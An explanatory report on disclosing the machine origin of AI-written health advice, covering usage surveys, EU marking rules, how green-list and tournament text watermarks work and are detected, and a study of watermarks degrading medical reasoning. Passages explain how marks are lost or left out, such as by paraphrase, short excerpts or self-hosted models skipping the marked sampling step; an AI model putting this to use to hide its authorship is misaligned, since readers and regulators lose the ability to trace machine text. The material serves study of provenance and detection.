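# Disclosing the machine origin of AI-generated health advice

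## What it means to disclose that health advice came from a machine

Disclosure of AI-generated health advice means telling people that a computer program wrote the medical information they are reading. The programs are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes their text as often indistinguishable from human writing. Disclosure can be a notice that anyone can read, or a hidden pattern that only software can find. The hope is that people will rely on the advice more wisely if they know where it came from. The European Union has written a version of disclosure into law.

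Suppose a woman has had a tight feeling in her chest since the morning and asks a chatbot whether she should see a doctor. She knows that a machine is answering. Now suppose a man logs in to his clinic's patient portal, the website where patients see test results and exchange messages with staff. He finds a message under his doctor's name explaining that a raised liver value is nothing to worry about. He cannot tell that a language model drafted it. He would have the same problem with a machine-written article on a health website or a machine-written paragraph that his sister forwarded.

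The woman already knows she is talking to a machine, but that does not tell her how far to trust its answer. France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN, warned in *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) that people project knowledge and moral qualities onto a chatbot even when they know it is a program. The man does not know that a machine was involved. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) raises his situation as an ethical problem, because patients may not realise that an AI system wrote or shaped a message, and they have a right to know.

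Reading closely would probably not help him. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people tweets written by humans or by GPT-3, an early language model. The participants struggled to tell the two apart, and they rated false tweets as true more often when GPT-3 had written them. A long article may be easier to identify as machine-written than a tweet, but GPT-3 is also several generations behind today's models.

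If the woman pastes the chatbot's answer into a message to her father, he is in the same situation as the man, because he receives medical advice with no sign of where it came from. Doctors can also receive a chatbot's advice through someone else. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) discusses patients who arrive at an appointment with a chatbot's interpretation of their symptoms.

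### Terms

Provenance means where a piece of content came from and how it was made, which here mainly means whether a machine wrote it. Marking means adding a machine-readable sign of AI origin to content, whether or not a reader can see the sign. One way to mark text is with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that a detector with the right key can find. A label is a visible or audible notice that AI made the content.

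A disclaimer warns about the limits of the advice and may not mention its origin. "Ask your doctor before you change your medication" is a disclaimer that could also appear under an article by a human journalist. ChatGPT has long displayed a line telling users that it can make mistakes. CNPEN thought users were likely to ignore or overlook this kind of warning.

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong or unsuited to the case. In a hypothetical example from Xie and colleagues, a chatbot reads the data from a diabetic patient's glucose monitor and suggests more long-acting insulin. The patient's specialist advises against it, because the patient has recently had episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that the data do not show. A patient who sides with the chatbot is over-relying. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right and would have helped. The woman with the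 tight chest is under-relying if the chatbot tells her to go to an emergency department and she stays at home because she thinks it is only a computer.

Calibrated reliance means following advice according to how likely it is to be right and how much harm an error would do. Suppose the advice is right with probability *p*, and that, compared with ignoring it, following right advice brings a benefit *B* and following wrong advice brings a loss *C*. Following it then makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. At *p* = 0.95, that holds as long as the loss is less than nineteen times the benefit. Advice of that quality is good enough for choosing a cough syrup but not for stopping a blood thinner, where the loss may be a stroke.

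A language model writes its advice one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the user's question *x* and the tokens already written, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, *p*(*v*ₜ | *x*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₜ₋₁). The program then selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Several tokens might be plausible after "take one tablet every", such as "day", "morning" or "eight", while "mol" is almost the only plausible one after "paraceta". A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is, and a watermark leaves a detectable pattern in the selections. This process does not check the finished sentence against a textbook or the patient's history, though many products now give the model search results or medical records as extra input.

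### How many people take health questions to AI

Most published figures count people like the woman with the chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those 65 and over.

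Other surveys worded the question differently and found similar levels of use. In a poll that ended in early March, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. West Health (2026), reporting a late-2025 survey with Gallup, put users at one in four adults, or more than 66 million people. The upward trend is more certain than any single estimate. In a separate poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

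OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that health care accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Both figures cover much more than symptoms. Users send 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone.

For most people, AI supplements other sources of health information. YouGov found that 8% of Americans go to AI tools first for health information, while 24% start with a search engine and 22% with a professional. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for a physical health question later saw a doctor or other provider. For the other four in ten or so, the chatbot may have been the last source they consulted.

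Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 5% of users called the information they got not too helpful or not at all helpful. Yet in KFF's May poll, 44% of all adults were not confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. Regular users were more likely to be confident than others (69% against 51%), which could reflect skill or just familiarity.

People in the man's position are much harder to count, because they cannot report AI use they never noticed. The best available sign is how many people are unsure. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) found that 46% of US adults did not know whether a provider had used AI in their care, while 16% believed one had and 37% believed none had. When asked about disclosure, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them, 80% wanted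 to know if AI explained their lab results, and 56% wanted to know even if it was only used to schedule an appointment.

Search engines reach even more people. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and many search engines now place an AI-written summary among the results. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read Google's version, AI Overviews. These readers did not go looking for AI, but they can find out from the heading that they are reading it.

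The survey numbers are therefore most reliable for chatbot users, who gain least from disclosure because they already know the advice came from a machine. Any benefit from marking and labelling must go mostly to other readers, and nobody has managed to count them.

### Where the proposal came from

The principle that people should know when they are dealing with AI predates ChatGPT. CNIL's *Overview and out perspective for artificial content detection solutions [1/2]*, from the French data protection authority's research lab, cites recommendations from the OECD in 2019 and UNESCO in 2021. Both asked the makers and operators of AI systems to tell people when they are interacting with one. The OECD did not specify how, and CNIL judged both texts inadequate for the problems that generative AI had since created.

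In April 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, De Angelis, Baglivo and colleagues published *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models*, among the earliest medical statements of the traceability problem. They warned of an "AI-driven infodemic", a flood of machine-written health misinformation too fast for public health bodies to answer. They noted that AI-written text could not yet be detected accurately and called for policies without delay. The technical remedy came from computer science, where Scott Aaronson had lectured on watermarking language models in 2022.

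CNPEN publicly recommended that remedy in its Opinion No. 7, adopted on 30 June 2023 after a French minister had asked for advice in February. The committee asked designers of large models to build in a watermark so that users could distinguish model output from human writing as far as reasonably possible, and it asked legislators to make watermarks compulsory. Its main argument was that if a text misleads or harms someone, people must be able to trace whether it came from an accountable person or from a machine, which can bear no responsibility.

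CNPEN proposed watermarks only for "sufficiently long and elaborate" output, which may well exclude a two-line portal message. It wanted watermarks to resist deliberate removal and to be interoperable, so that checking software would work on text from any company's model, but it called these two aims hard to reconcile. It accepted that no watermark could offer a guarantee, but still thought the requirement necessary on ethical grounds.

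Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, traces the idea of watermarking AI-generated text from Opinion No. 7 through a 2023 G7 meeting in Japan to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers, the bodies that put AI systems on the market, to mark those systems' output. The Act's criteria include robustness and interoperability. Souverain credits the opinion with being the first to propose identifying model text by watermark. This can be true only among official bodies, since the opinion cites a 2022 paper by Grinbaum and Adomaitis, *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*. The research project TechEthos later added a condition directly relevant to patients, that human users should find watermarks easy to verify.

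Later medical proposals focus more on what the reader sees. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (2025) examined publicly available custom health chatbots and proposed that developers keep professional titles such as "doctor" out of the chatbots' names and descriptions. Xie and colleagues propose that any AI-written account a patient brings to a clinic should identify the platform and the data behind it.

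### From the mark to the reader's decision

All these proposals assume five things: someone marks the text, the mark survives until the text reaches its reader, someone can detect the mark, the reader is told that the text came from a machine, and the reader then relies on the advice more sensibly than before.

When a man's sister forwards him health advice from a chatbot, a watermark can help him only if several conditions are met. The company behind the chatbot must have watermarked the answer, and the watermark must survive his sister's cutting and rewording. The messaging app, or the man himself, must have a detector that uses the company's key. A notice must appear where he will see it, in words he understands. He must then act more wisely than he would have without the notice, such as by ringing the clinic before he stops a medicine.

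Moderate losses at each link compound. If each of the five links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold 59% of the time. If each held 80% of the time, the chain would hold 33% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a good result at one link is weak evidence about the outcome. For misinformation, Baydili and colleagues likewise treat production, spread, credibility, changed behaviour and clinical harm as separate outcomes, and they do not take evidence of one as evidence of the next.

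The clinic knows that it used a language model for the portal message, so it can say so under the message without a watermark or a detector. Hidden watermarks are useful when text has spread beyond the people who generated it, or when those people would rather not disclose where it came from.

Failures at different steps of disclosure also have different effects. A lost watermark usually leaves the reader knowing no more than before, but it may mislead once people expect labels, because they could then take unlabelled machine text for human writing. A detector that wrongly flags a doctor's own words may lead readers to ignore sound advice. Even accurate disclosure can cause under-reliance, since a reader who would have heeded a correct warning may dismiss it after learning that AI wrote it.

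### Why origin is not accuracy

That danger exists because a label tells patients where advice came from, when what they most need to know is whether it is correct. Baydili and colleagues state that AI origin alone does not make content misinformation, and that checking accuracy and detecting AI are separate tasks. Text written by people can also be wrong and do harm. In a randomised study conducted before ChatGPT existed, Loomba and colleagues showed that exposure to online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated.

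In the earlier inequality, *p* is the chance that the advice is right. A label can improve a reader's decision about whether to follow the advice only by improving their estimate of *p* or of the harm an error would do. If machine and human texts on some topic are wrong equally often, the label carries no information about *p*. Suppose instead that a chatbot errs in one answer out of twenty and the average health website in one out of ten. Readers who treat "made by AI" as a warning and go to the website instead double their risk of bad advice.

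The category "AI" is also very broad. In a study that Baydili and colleagues cite, Modi and colleagues instructed five language models to mislead people about health, and 88 of 100 answers contained disinformation. That figure doesn't measure error rates in ordinary use, but the label "AI" would apply both to those answers and to the careful replies of a well-tested medical assistant.

*Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) describes AI systems as producing text in an expert's style with no professional accountability behind it. A reader told that advice came from a machine therefore knows that there may be no one to call back and no licence at stake, and may also guess that nobody has examined the patient. Xie and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months. A chatbot may explain the test correctly, and a patient may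 still misjudge a particular value, because the right target depends on other illnesses and on the risk of low blood sugar. Even if the explanation is accurate, it helps the patient to know that it was written without access to their chart.

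## How AI-written text is marked as it is generated

A hospital can attach proof of origin to a PDF that a language model wrote, but a sentence copied out of the file no longer carries that proof. A company that wants its model's text to stay recognisable therefore has to put a mark into the choice of words while the model is writing.

### Signed credentials for files

The usual way to prove a file's origin is a Content Credential, often called C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. A credential is a short record in the file's metadata, which travels with the file but doesn't appear on the page. It can show which tool made or processed the file, and when. The tool's maker signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changes the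 file afterwards.

OpenAI puts credentials on images and on PDFs that users export from its tools. Claude attaches them to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). These credentials are easy to lose, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the actions that can strip or break them.

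A study for the European Commission by Puccetti (2026), *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, rates signed metadata as fully reliable, in the sense that nobody can forge it. But only richer file formats can hold it, and anyone can remove it. Puccetti suggests metadata for sensitive material such as AI-generated medical documents. That would work well for a discharge letter that a hospital sends to a family doctor as a PDF. But if the patient copies the paragraph about her tablets into a message to her daughter, the metadata isn't copied with the text.

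Developers have also tried marking plain text by inserting special characters that readers do not notice. Dathathri and colleagues warn that such edits can leave visible traces, and retyping the text removes the characters. A company could also store every answer its model gives and compare suspect texts with the archive. For health advice, this would mean keeping a permanent record of what people asked about their health.

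A watermark in the word choices survives copying and pasting, but it is less secure than a signature. Puccetti points out that if a watermark is robust enough to survive editing, a third party can change the text without removing it. Someone could change "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a watermarked answer, and a detector would still trace the passage to the company's model.

### A watermark made of green words

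The simplest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Just before the model picks each token, the program does four things:

1. It combines the previous token with a key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to split the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, which is often one half.
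3. It adds a small bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities as usual and draws the next token.

The split changes with every token, so no word is permanently green. "Fluids" may be green after "of" and red after "drink". *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a later version that computes the split from the last several tokens instead of only the last one.

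Suppose the model has written "Drink plenty of" and gives "water" and "fluids" a 50% chance each of coming next. If only "fluids" is green and δ is 2, the value in the main experiments, the probability of "fluids" rises to 88%. Readers would not notice the change, since either word is fine.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a harsher rule that banned red tokens altogether, but rejected it because some words have no substitute. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", which a ban would forbid about half the time. A ban would also stop a model from finishing "paracetamol" about half the time. The bonus avoids this problem. If "mol" has a 99.9% chance of following "paraceta" and is red, while all the alternatives are green, its chance falls only to 99.3%.

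To look for the watermark, a detector needs the key and the text but not the language model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote the text without the key would hit the green list about as often as chance predicts, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds chance:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

*G* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the total number of tokens. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected count, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it contains 130, the surplus is 30 and *z* is 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as marked when *z* > 4, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked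 texts.

The following calculations compare that passage with a short one and with a factual one:

| Passage | Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | *z* | Odds of so many green tokens in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Short message | 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.90 | about 1 in 35 |
| Factual passage | 200 | 118 | 100 | 2.55 | about 1 in 180 |

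The short message has the same share of green tokens as the ordinary prose, 65%, but it gives the detector much less evidence. For a fixed share of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the text's length. At 65% green, a text needs 178 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.

Repetition can distort the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name many times will have a misleadingly high count. The same could happen with an article that says "atrial fibrillation" thirty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

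### Why factual passages carry a weak mark

The factual passage in the table has 200 tokens, but only 60 of them had plausible alternatives. The watermark worked well on those 60, and 48 came out green. It could not influence the other 140, so half of them, 70, were green by chance. That makes 118 green tokens in total, and *z* drops to 2.55.

Dosing instructions are hard to watermark because they leave a model little choice of words. In "take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days", the number, unit, drug and schedule all have to be right. The model might write "a week" for "seven days", or open with "you should take", but not much else can vary. The watermark is therefore mostly in the wording around the medical facts. A reader who copies only the line with the dose may copy almost none of the watermark, although an error there would do the most harm.

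Entropy measures how much freedom the model has in choosing the next word. For probabilities *p*ₖ, it is −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, in bits. Two equally likely words give 1 bit, two words at 99% and 1% give 0.08 bits, and a word that is certain gives 0 bits.

The detector in this scheme cannot distinguish the 60 free tokens from the 140 fixed ones, because it has access only to the text and not to the model's probabilities. If it could score the free tokens alone, *z* would be 4.65, well above the threshold. Including the fixed tokens dilutes the evidence, so a passage with the same mixture would need about 490 tokens to reach a *z* of 4. A *z* of 2.55 would pass a test with a lower threshold, but that test would wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

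Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected share of green tokens in a text. The bound depends on a variant of entropy they call spike entropy, *S* = Σ *p*ₖ/(1 + *mp*ₖ), where *m* is a constant that depends on γ and δ. With their settings of γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the expected share is at least 0.88 times the average *S*. This minimum is exactly 50%, the same as chance, for a token with no alternatives, and approaches 88% for a token with a great many equally likely alternatives.

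They then tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small language model generated from prompts taken from news-like text. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens (80%) were green, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold of 4. Those that failed tended to have low entropy, often because the model was reproducing memorized human-written text. A chatbot would be doing much the same if it reproduced the standard wording of a patient leaflet.

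The 98.4% figure probably overstates how well the method works on today's medical chatbots. News prose allows more choice of words than dosing advice, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token. Training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. As a medical model becomes more certain of the right word, its text becomes harder to watermark.

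All of these schemes work by influencing word choices, so they have nothing to shift when the next word is nearly certain. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model's watermark, makes the same point about tests for whether a watermark is present. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word can only be "Mathematica". OpenAI warns that a detector may fail to find its watermark in very factual or precise answers.

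The watermark also depends on who chose the words, not on who gave the advice. Anthropic explains that if Claude just corrects the grammar of a person's text, only those few corrections can carry the mark, and it may be too faint to detect. But a translation by Claude carries a full mark, because Claude chose every word. If Claude translated a doctor's advice into Polish for a patient, the result would look machine-written to a detector even if the doctor had made every medical judgement in it.

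### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, chooses each token through a tournament rather than with a green list. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, then uses a key to decide which candidate wins each match.

The program begins by combining the key with the last four tokens to get a seed. From the seed it computes several scores for each word, and each score is 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. Take the sentence "Drink plenty of" again, and suppose the model gives "water" a probability of 50%, "fluids" 40% and "liquids" 10%. With three rounds, the scores might be these:

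| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fluids | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| liquids | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A three-round tournament needs eight candidate words. The program draws them from the model's probabilities, so the same word can appear several times. For example, it might draw "water" four times, "fluids" three times and "liquids" once, then pair them at random.

In the first round, "fluids" beats "water" in two matches because it scores 1 and "water" scores 0. The third match pairs "water" with "water", so "water" advances. The fourth pairs "fluids" with "liquids". Both score 1, and a random tie-break picks "fluids". Three copies of "fluids" and one of "water" remain.

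In the second round, "water" has the higher score and beats one copy of "fluids". The other two copies of "fluids" are paired with each other, so the final is between "water" and "fluids". "Fluids" has the higher score in the third set, so the model writes "Drink plenty of fluids".

A detector with the key can recompute the winning word's scores without knowing the other candidates. "Fluids" scored 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. The detector averages these scores over all rounds and all tokens in the text. Text from another source should average about 0.5, because its author chose words without knowing the scores, while watermarked text should average somewhat more.

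The expected score from one round has an exact formula. If the two entrants are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both words do. If the entrants are the same word, the winner scores 1 half the time. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + (1 − Σ*p*ₖ²)/4, where Σ*p*ₖ² is the chance of drawing the same word twice. For "water", "fluids" and "liquids", it is 0.645. For "mol" after "paraceta", with a probability of 99%, it is about 0.505, hardly different from unmarked text. In a tournament with eight entrants, all eight would usually be "mol", so the scores could not change which word was chosen.

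More rounds give the detector more evidence per token, but each round uses up some of the available entropy, and later rounds add less. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing every entrant would then mean over a billion draws per token, so the paper also gives a faster way to do the calculation.

### Changing the odds or changing the dice

Both schemes favour some words over others at any given moment, but they differ in their average effect over all the lists or scores that the key might have produced.

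Suppose a model gives a usual word a 90% probability and a rarer one 10%. Under the green-list scheme with a bonus of δ = 2 for green words, both words may be green, both may be red, or only one may be green. Averaged over these cases, the usual word appears 83% of the time and the rarer one 17%, because the bonus raises the probability of an unlikely green word more than that of a likely one. The scheme therefore makes rarer wordings more common than they would be without it, which matters if they are also worse.

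In a tournament with two entrants per match, the two words' average chances of winning stay at 90% and 10%. The usual word wins 99% of the time when it scores higher, 81% when the rarer word scores higher, and 90% when they tie, so the gains and losses cancel out. Dathathri and colleagues call such a scheme non-distortionary. They also describe a version with more than two entrants per match, which leaves a stronger mark but distorts the probabilities.

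Anthropic compares the non-distortionary approach to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows the digits can later check whether the moves match. The idea goes back to Aaronson's 2022 scheme, which uses the key to give each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability. Each word is chosen with exactly its original probability.

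Aaronson's scheme always picks the same token for a given key and preceding words, so a patient who asked the same question twice could get the same answer. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety between answers in the version they tested. They also describe a precaution called repeated context masking, which keeps the mark from biasing word choice in the same way each time a phrase recurs, though stronger guarantees of this kind can make the mark harder to detect.

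OpenAI designed its own scheme, textGrain, to control that loss. The system prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones. The key selects a set, and the model makes a fresh random draw from it. Lead author Li Xiang, interviewed in the Chinese science press for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), gives the example of a weather sentence in which "warm" and "cold" each have a 50% chance. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so it stays at 50% on average.

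OpenAI calls the method in its technical report "entropy-calibrated" watermarking, and the example shows why. A 50/50 choice has one bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the mark removes about an eighth of the entropy. Aaronson's scheme would remove all of it. OpenAI can set a limit on the total loss and allow more of it where the mark would otherwise be too weak.

### Which companies mark their text

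In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. Staff disagreed about releasing them, and some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* adds the concerns that people could circumvent the watermark and that it might affect writers who do not write in English.

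Google acted earlier, announcing SynthID for images in August 2023 and extending it to text in May 2024, according to PPC Land. It was using the text version in Gemini by the time Dathathri and colleagues published their paper that October. Businesses that use Gemini through its API, the service that connects other companies' software to the model, may not know that their text carries the watermark too. On Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent first told a developer that it did not, then checked with the team, apologised and corrected the answer.

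European law then led other companies to commit to marking. The AI Act's marking requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. A code of practice explains how providers can comply, and around 190 have signed it, according to Anthropic. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, announced Google's signature on 24 July. The Australian Computer Society lists Meta and Microsoft among the other companies that have agreed to the rules.

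Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide and also covers the main models when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

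Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings that limit which tokens the model can pick. Developers of medical software have a reason to lower the temperature, since this makes answers more consistent, but it also reduces the randomness that the watermark depends on.

OpenAI released its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026). It was to reach eligible ChatGPT users in the EU, along with users of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, over the following weeks. OpenAI's help pages now describe ChatGPT text in the EU as watermarked. Outside the EU, OpenAI does not watermark ChatGPT text by default. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark is off by default for API customers in every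 country, but they can turn it on for selected models.

The two companies have read the same law differently. The machine-learning researcher Raschka asked why Anthropic could not limit the mark to EU users, since it affects only how the model picks tokens and needs no retraining. A reader replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up. Raschka found this too strict and compared it to banning a drug in the United States because someone might export it to Europe. Anthropic's own reason is that it does not yet have a durable way to restrict the mark by region.

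Whether a patient's health advice carries a watermark depends on which AI service wrote it and, in some cases, on the settings. If a woman in Ohio asks Claude about her chest pain and forwards the answer to a cousin in Lyon, the answer can carry a watermark, whereas an answer from ChatGPT would have none. A portal message that an American clinic drafts through OpenAI's API carries one only if the clinic or its software supplier has turned the feature on.

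Models that anyone can download are even harder to cover. SynthID-Text changes only the sampling step, when the program draws a token. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Puccetti treats such models as an additional challenge for marking because individuals can also retrain them to behave differently. The operator of a health website could use one to publish unmarked machine-written articles.

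### The 200-token threshold

Under the EU code, companies do not have to watermark outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analysis who co-chaired the drafting, argues that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and says the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). OpenAI gives a different reason, that short passages usually contain too little text for reliable detection.

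Under the green-list formula, a 200-token text passes the threshold of 4 if 129 of its tokens (65%) are green, while a 40-token text needs 33 (83%). To make a 40-token message detectable, a company would have to push the model's word choices much harder toward green tokens, and the wording would be more likely to suffer.

Detection improves gradually as passages get longer, with no abrupt change at 200 tokens. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target of 1% false positives, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Rates for dosing instructions are probably closer to those for mathematics than to those for psychology, because dosing instructions allow little choice of wording.

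Detection rates also vary by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts on varied topics, translated them into the other official EU languages and measured how often it could detect the mark in each. The rate was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages with rates under 60%.

A portal message about a raised liver value might be 60 words long, so the code would not require the company behind the model to watermark it, in any language. The threshold applies to what the model writes, but longer answers can reach readers in pieces. A chatbot's 600-word answer about blood thinners easily exceeds the threshold, but someone who forwards only the paragraph on what to do about a missed dose may send fewer than 100 tokens.

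## What watermarking does to medical text

A watermark changes how a model picks its words, so it could make the model pick a wrong one. A slightly worse word does little harm in most writing, but in medical text one wrong token can turn a drug's name into another drug's name or one that doesn't exist.

Any errors that watermarking adds would also reach people who gain nothing from the watermark, such as a woman who asks a chatbot about tightness in her chest.

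This became a public dispute in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry a watermark. The technology writer John Gruber attacked the plan in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He thought it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about a text's origin. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) describes the pushback, in which many people debated how anyone would measure quality and some argued that watermarking does not affect it.

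### Five watermarks on medical exam questions

Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough medical test so far in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*. They gave medical exam questions to 11 language models and 7 vision-language models, which also read images, and compared the answers with and without a watermark. One exam, MedQA, has 2,000 four-option questions from US medical licensing exams, and the other, MedXpertQA-MM, has 2,000 five-option questions with X-rays, pathology slides or other images. The models had to explain their reasoning before choosing an option.

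The five watermarks were the green-list scheme, Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text, DipMark and PPL. DipMark keeps the model's average word probabilities unchanged, and three of the study's researchers had helped to develop PPL. Rieff and colleagues looked for the weakest setting of each watermark that reached a true positive rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1%, and examined the answers at that setting.

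An exam score depends only on the final letter, so another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the reasoning for flaws such as invented terms, misread patient details and self-contradictions, with no indication of which answers carried a watermark. A physician then annotated 650 of the outputs, also blind. The physician and the model agreed well on invented terms, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.42 for real terms used wrongly, so those counts are less reliable.

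### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Accuracy mostly stayed within the range of ordinary variation. The clear exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and two large medical models, OpenBioLLM-70B and UltraMedical-70B. The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of the drops. For example, UltraMedical's accuracy under PPL falls by about 17 percentage points in one table and 39.5 in another.

Watermarking harmed reasoning more than accuracy. Without a watermark, 11.4% of the answers from Phi-4-14B, a general-purpose model, were correct but had at least one flaw in the reasoning. With a strong SynthID watermark, that share rose to 26.3%, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points.

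Some watermarked answers contained invented names. They recommended "Pentaprazole" instead of pantoprazole, a common stomach medicine, and mentioned "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. Others used real terms wrongly. One recommended beta-blockers over calcium channel blockers for patients with the lung disease COPD, which is the wrong way round because beta-blockers can tighten the airways. A spell-checker might catch "Pentaprazole" but not the advice on beta-blockers.

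Lingshu-7B, a small medical model that reads images, had the largest increase in invented terms. Under SynthID, the rate rose from 1.5 to about 41 per 100 questions, while the model's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. But without a watermark it answered just 24% of the five-option questions correctly, and guessing would give 20%. Its accuracy had little room to fall, so the small drop is no evidence that the watermark is harmless.

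Another of the paper's headline figures is that, when a model answered a question correctly both with and without the watermark, up to about 40% of the paired explanations made incompatible diagnostic claims. This figure is harder to interpret because Rieff and colleagues do not report how often two unwatermarked answers to the same question conflict, and a model that samples its words at random can contradict itself without any watermark. On the small model MedGemma-4B, the rate was between 32% and 38% under all five schemes, including DipMark, which did the least damage elsewhere. Much of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary randomness.

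The damage also varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B, a large general-purpose model, kept its accuracy under every scheme, although PPL added 89 misspelled medical terms per 100 questions. In a small check of two vision-language models, a clinician rated answers as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable, and the harm rate counted each borderline answer as half an unacceptable one. Lingshu's rate rose from about 0.27 to between 0.5 and 0.8 under the strongest watermarks. The rate for Gemma-4-31B, a larger general-purpose model, mostly stayed near 0.12. Each watermarked setting had only five answers, too few to measure the harm rate reliably.

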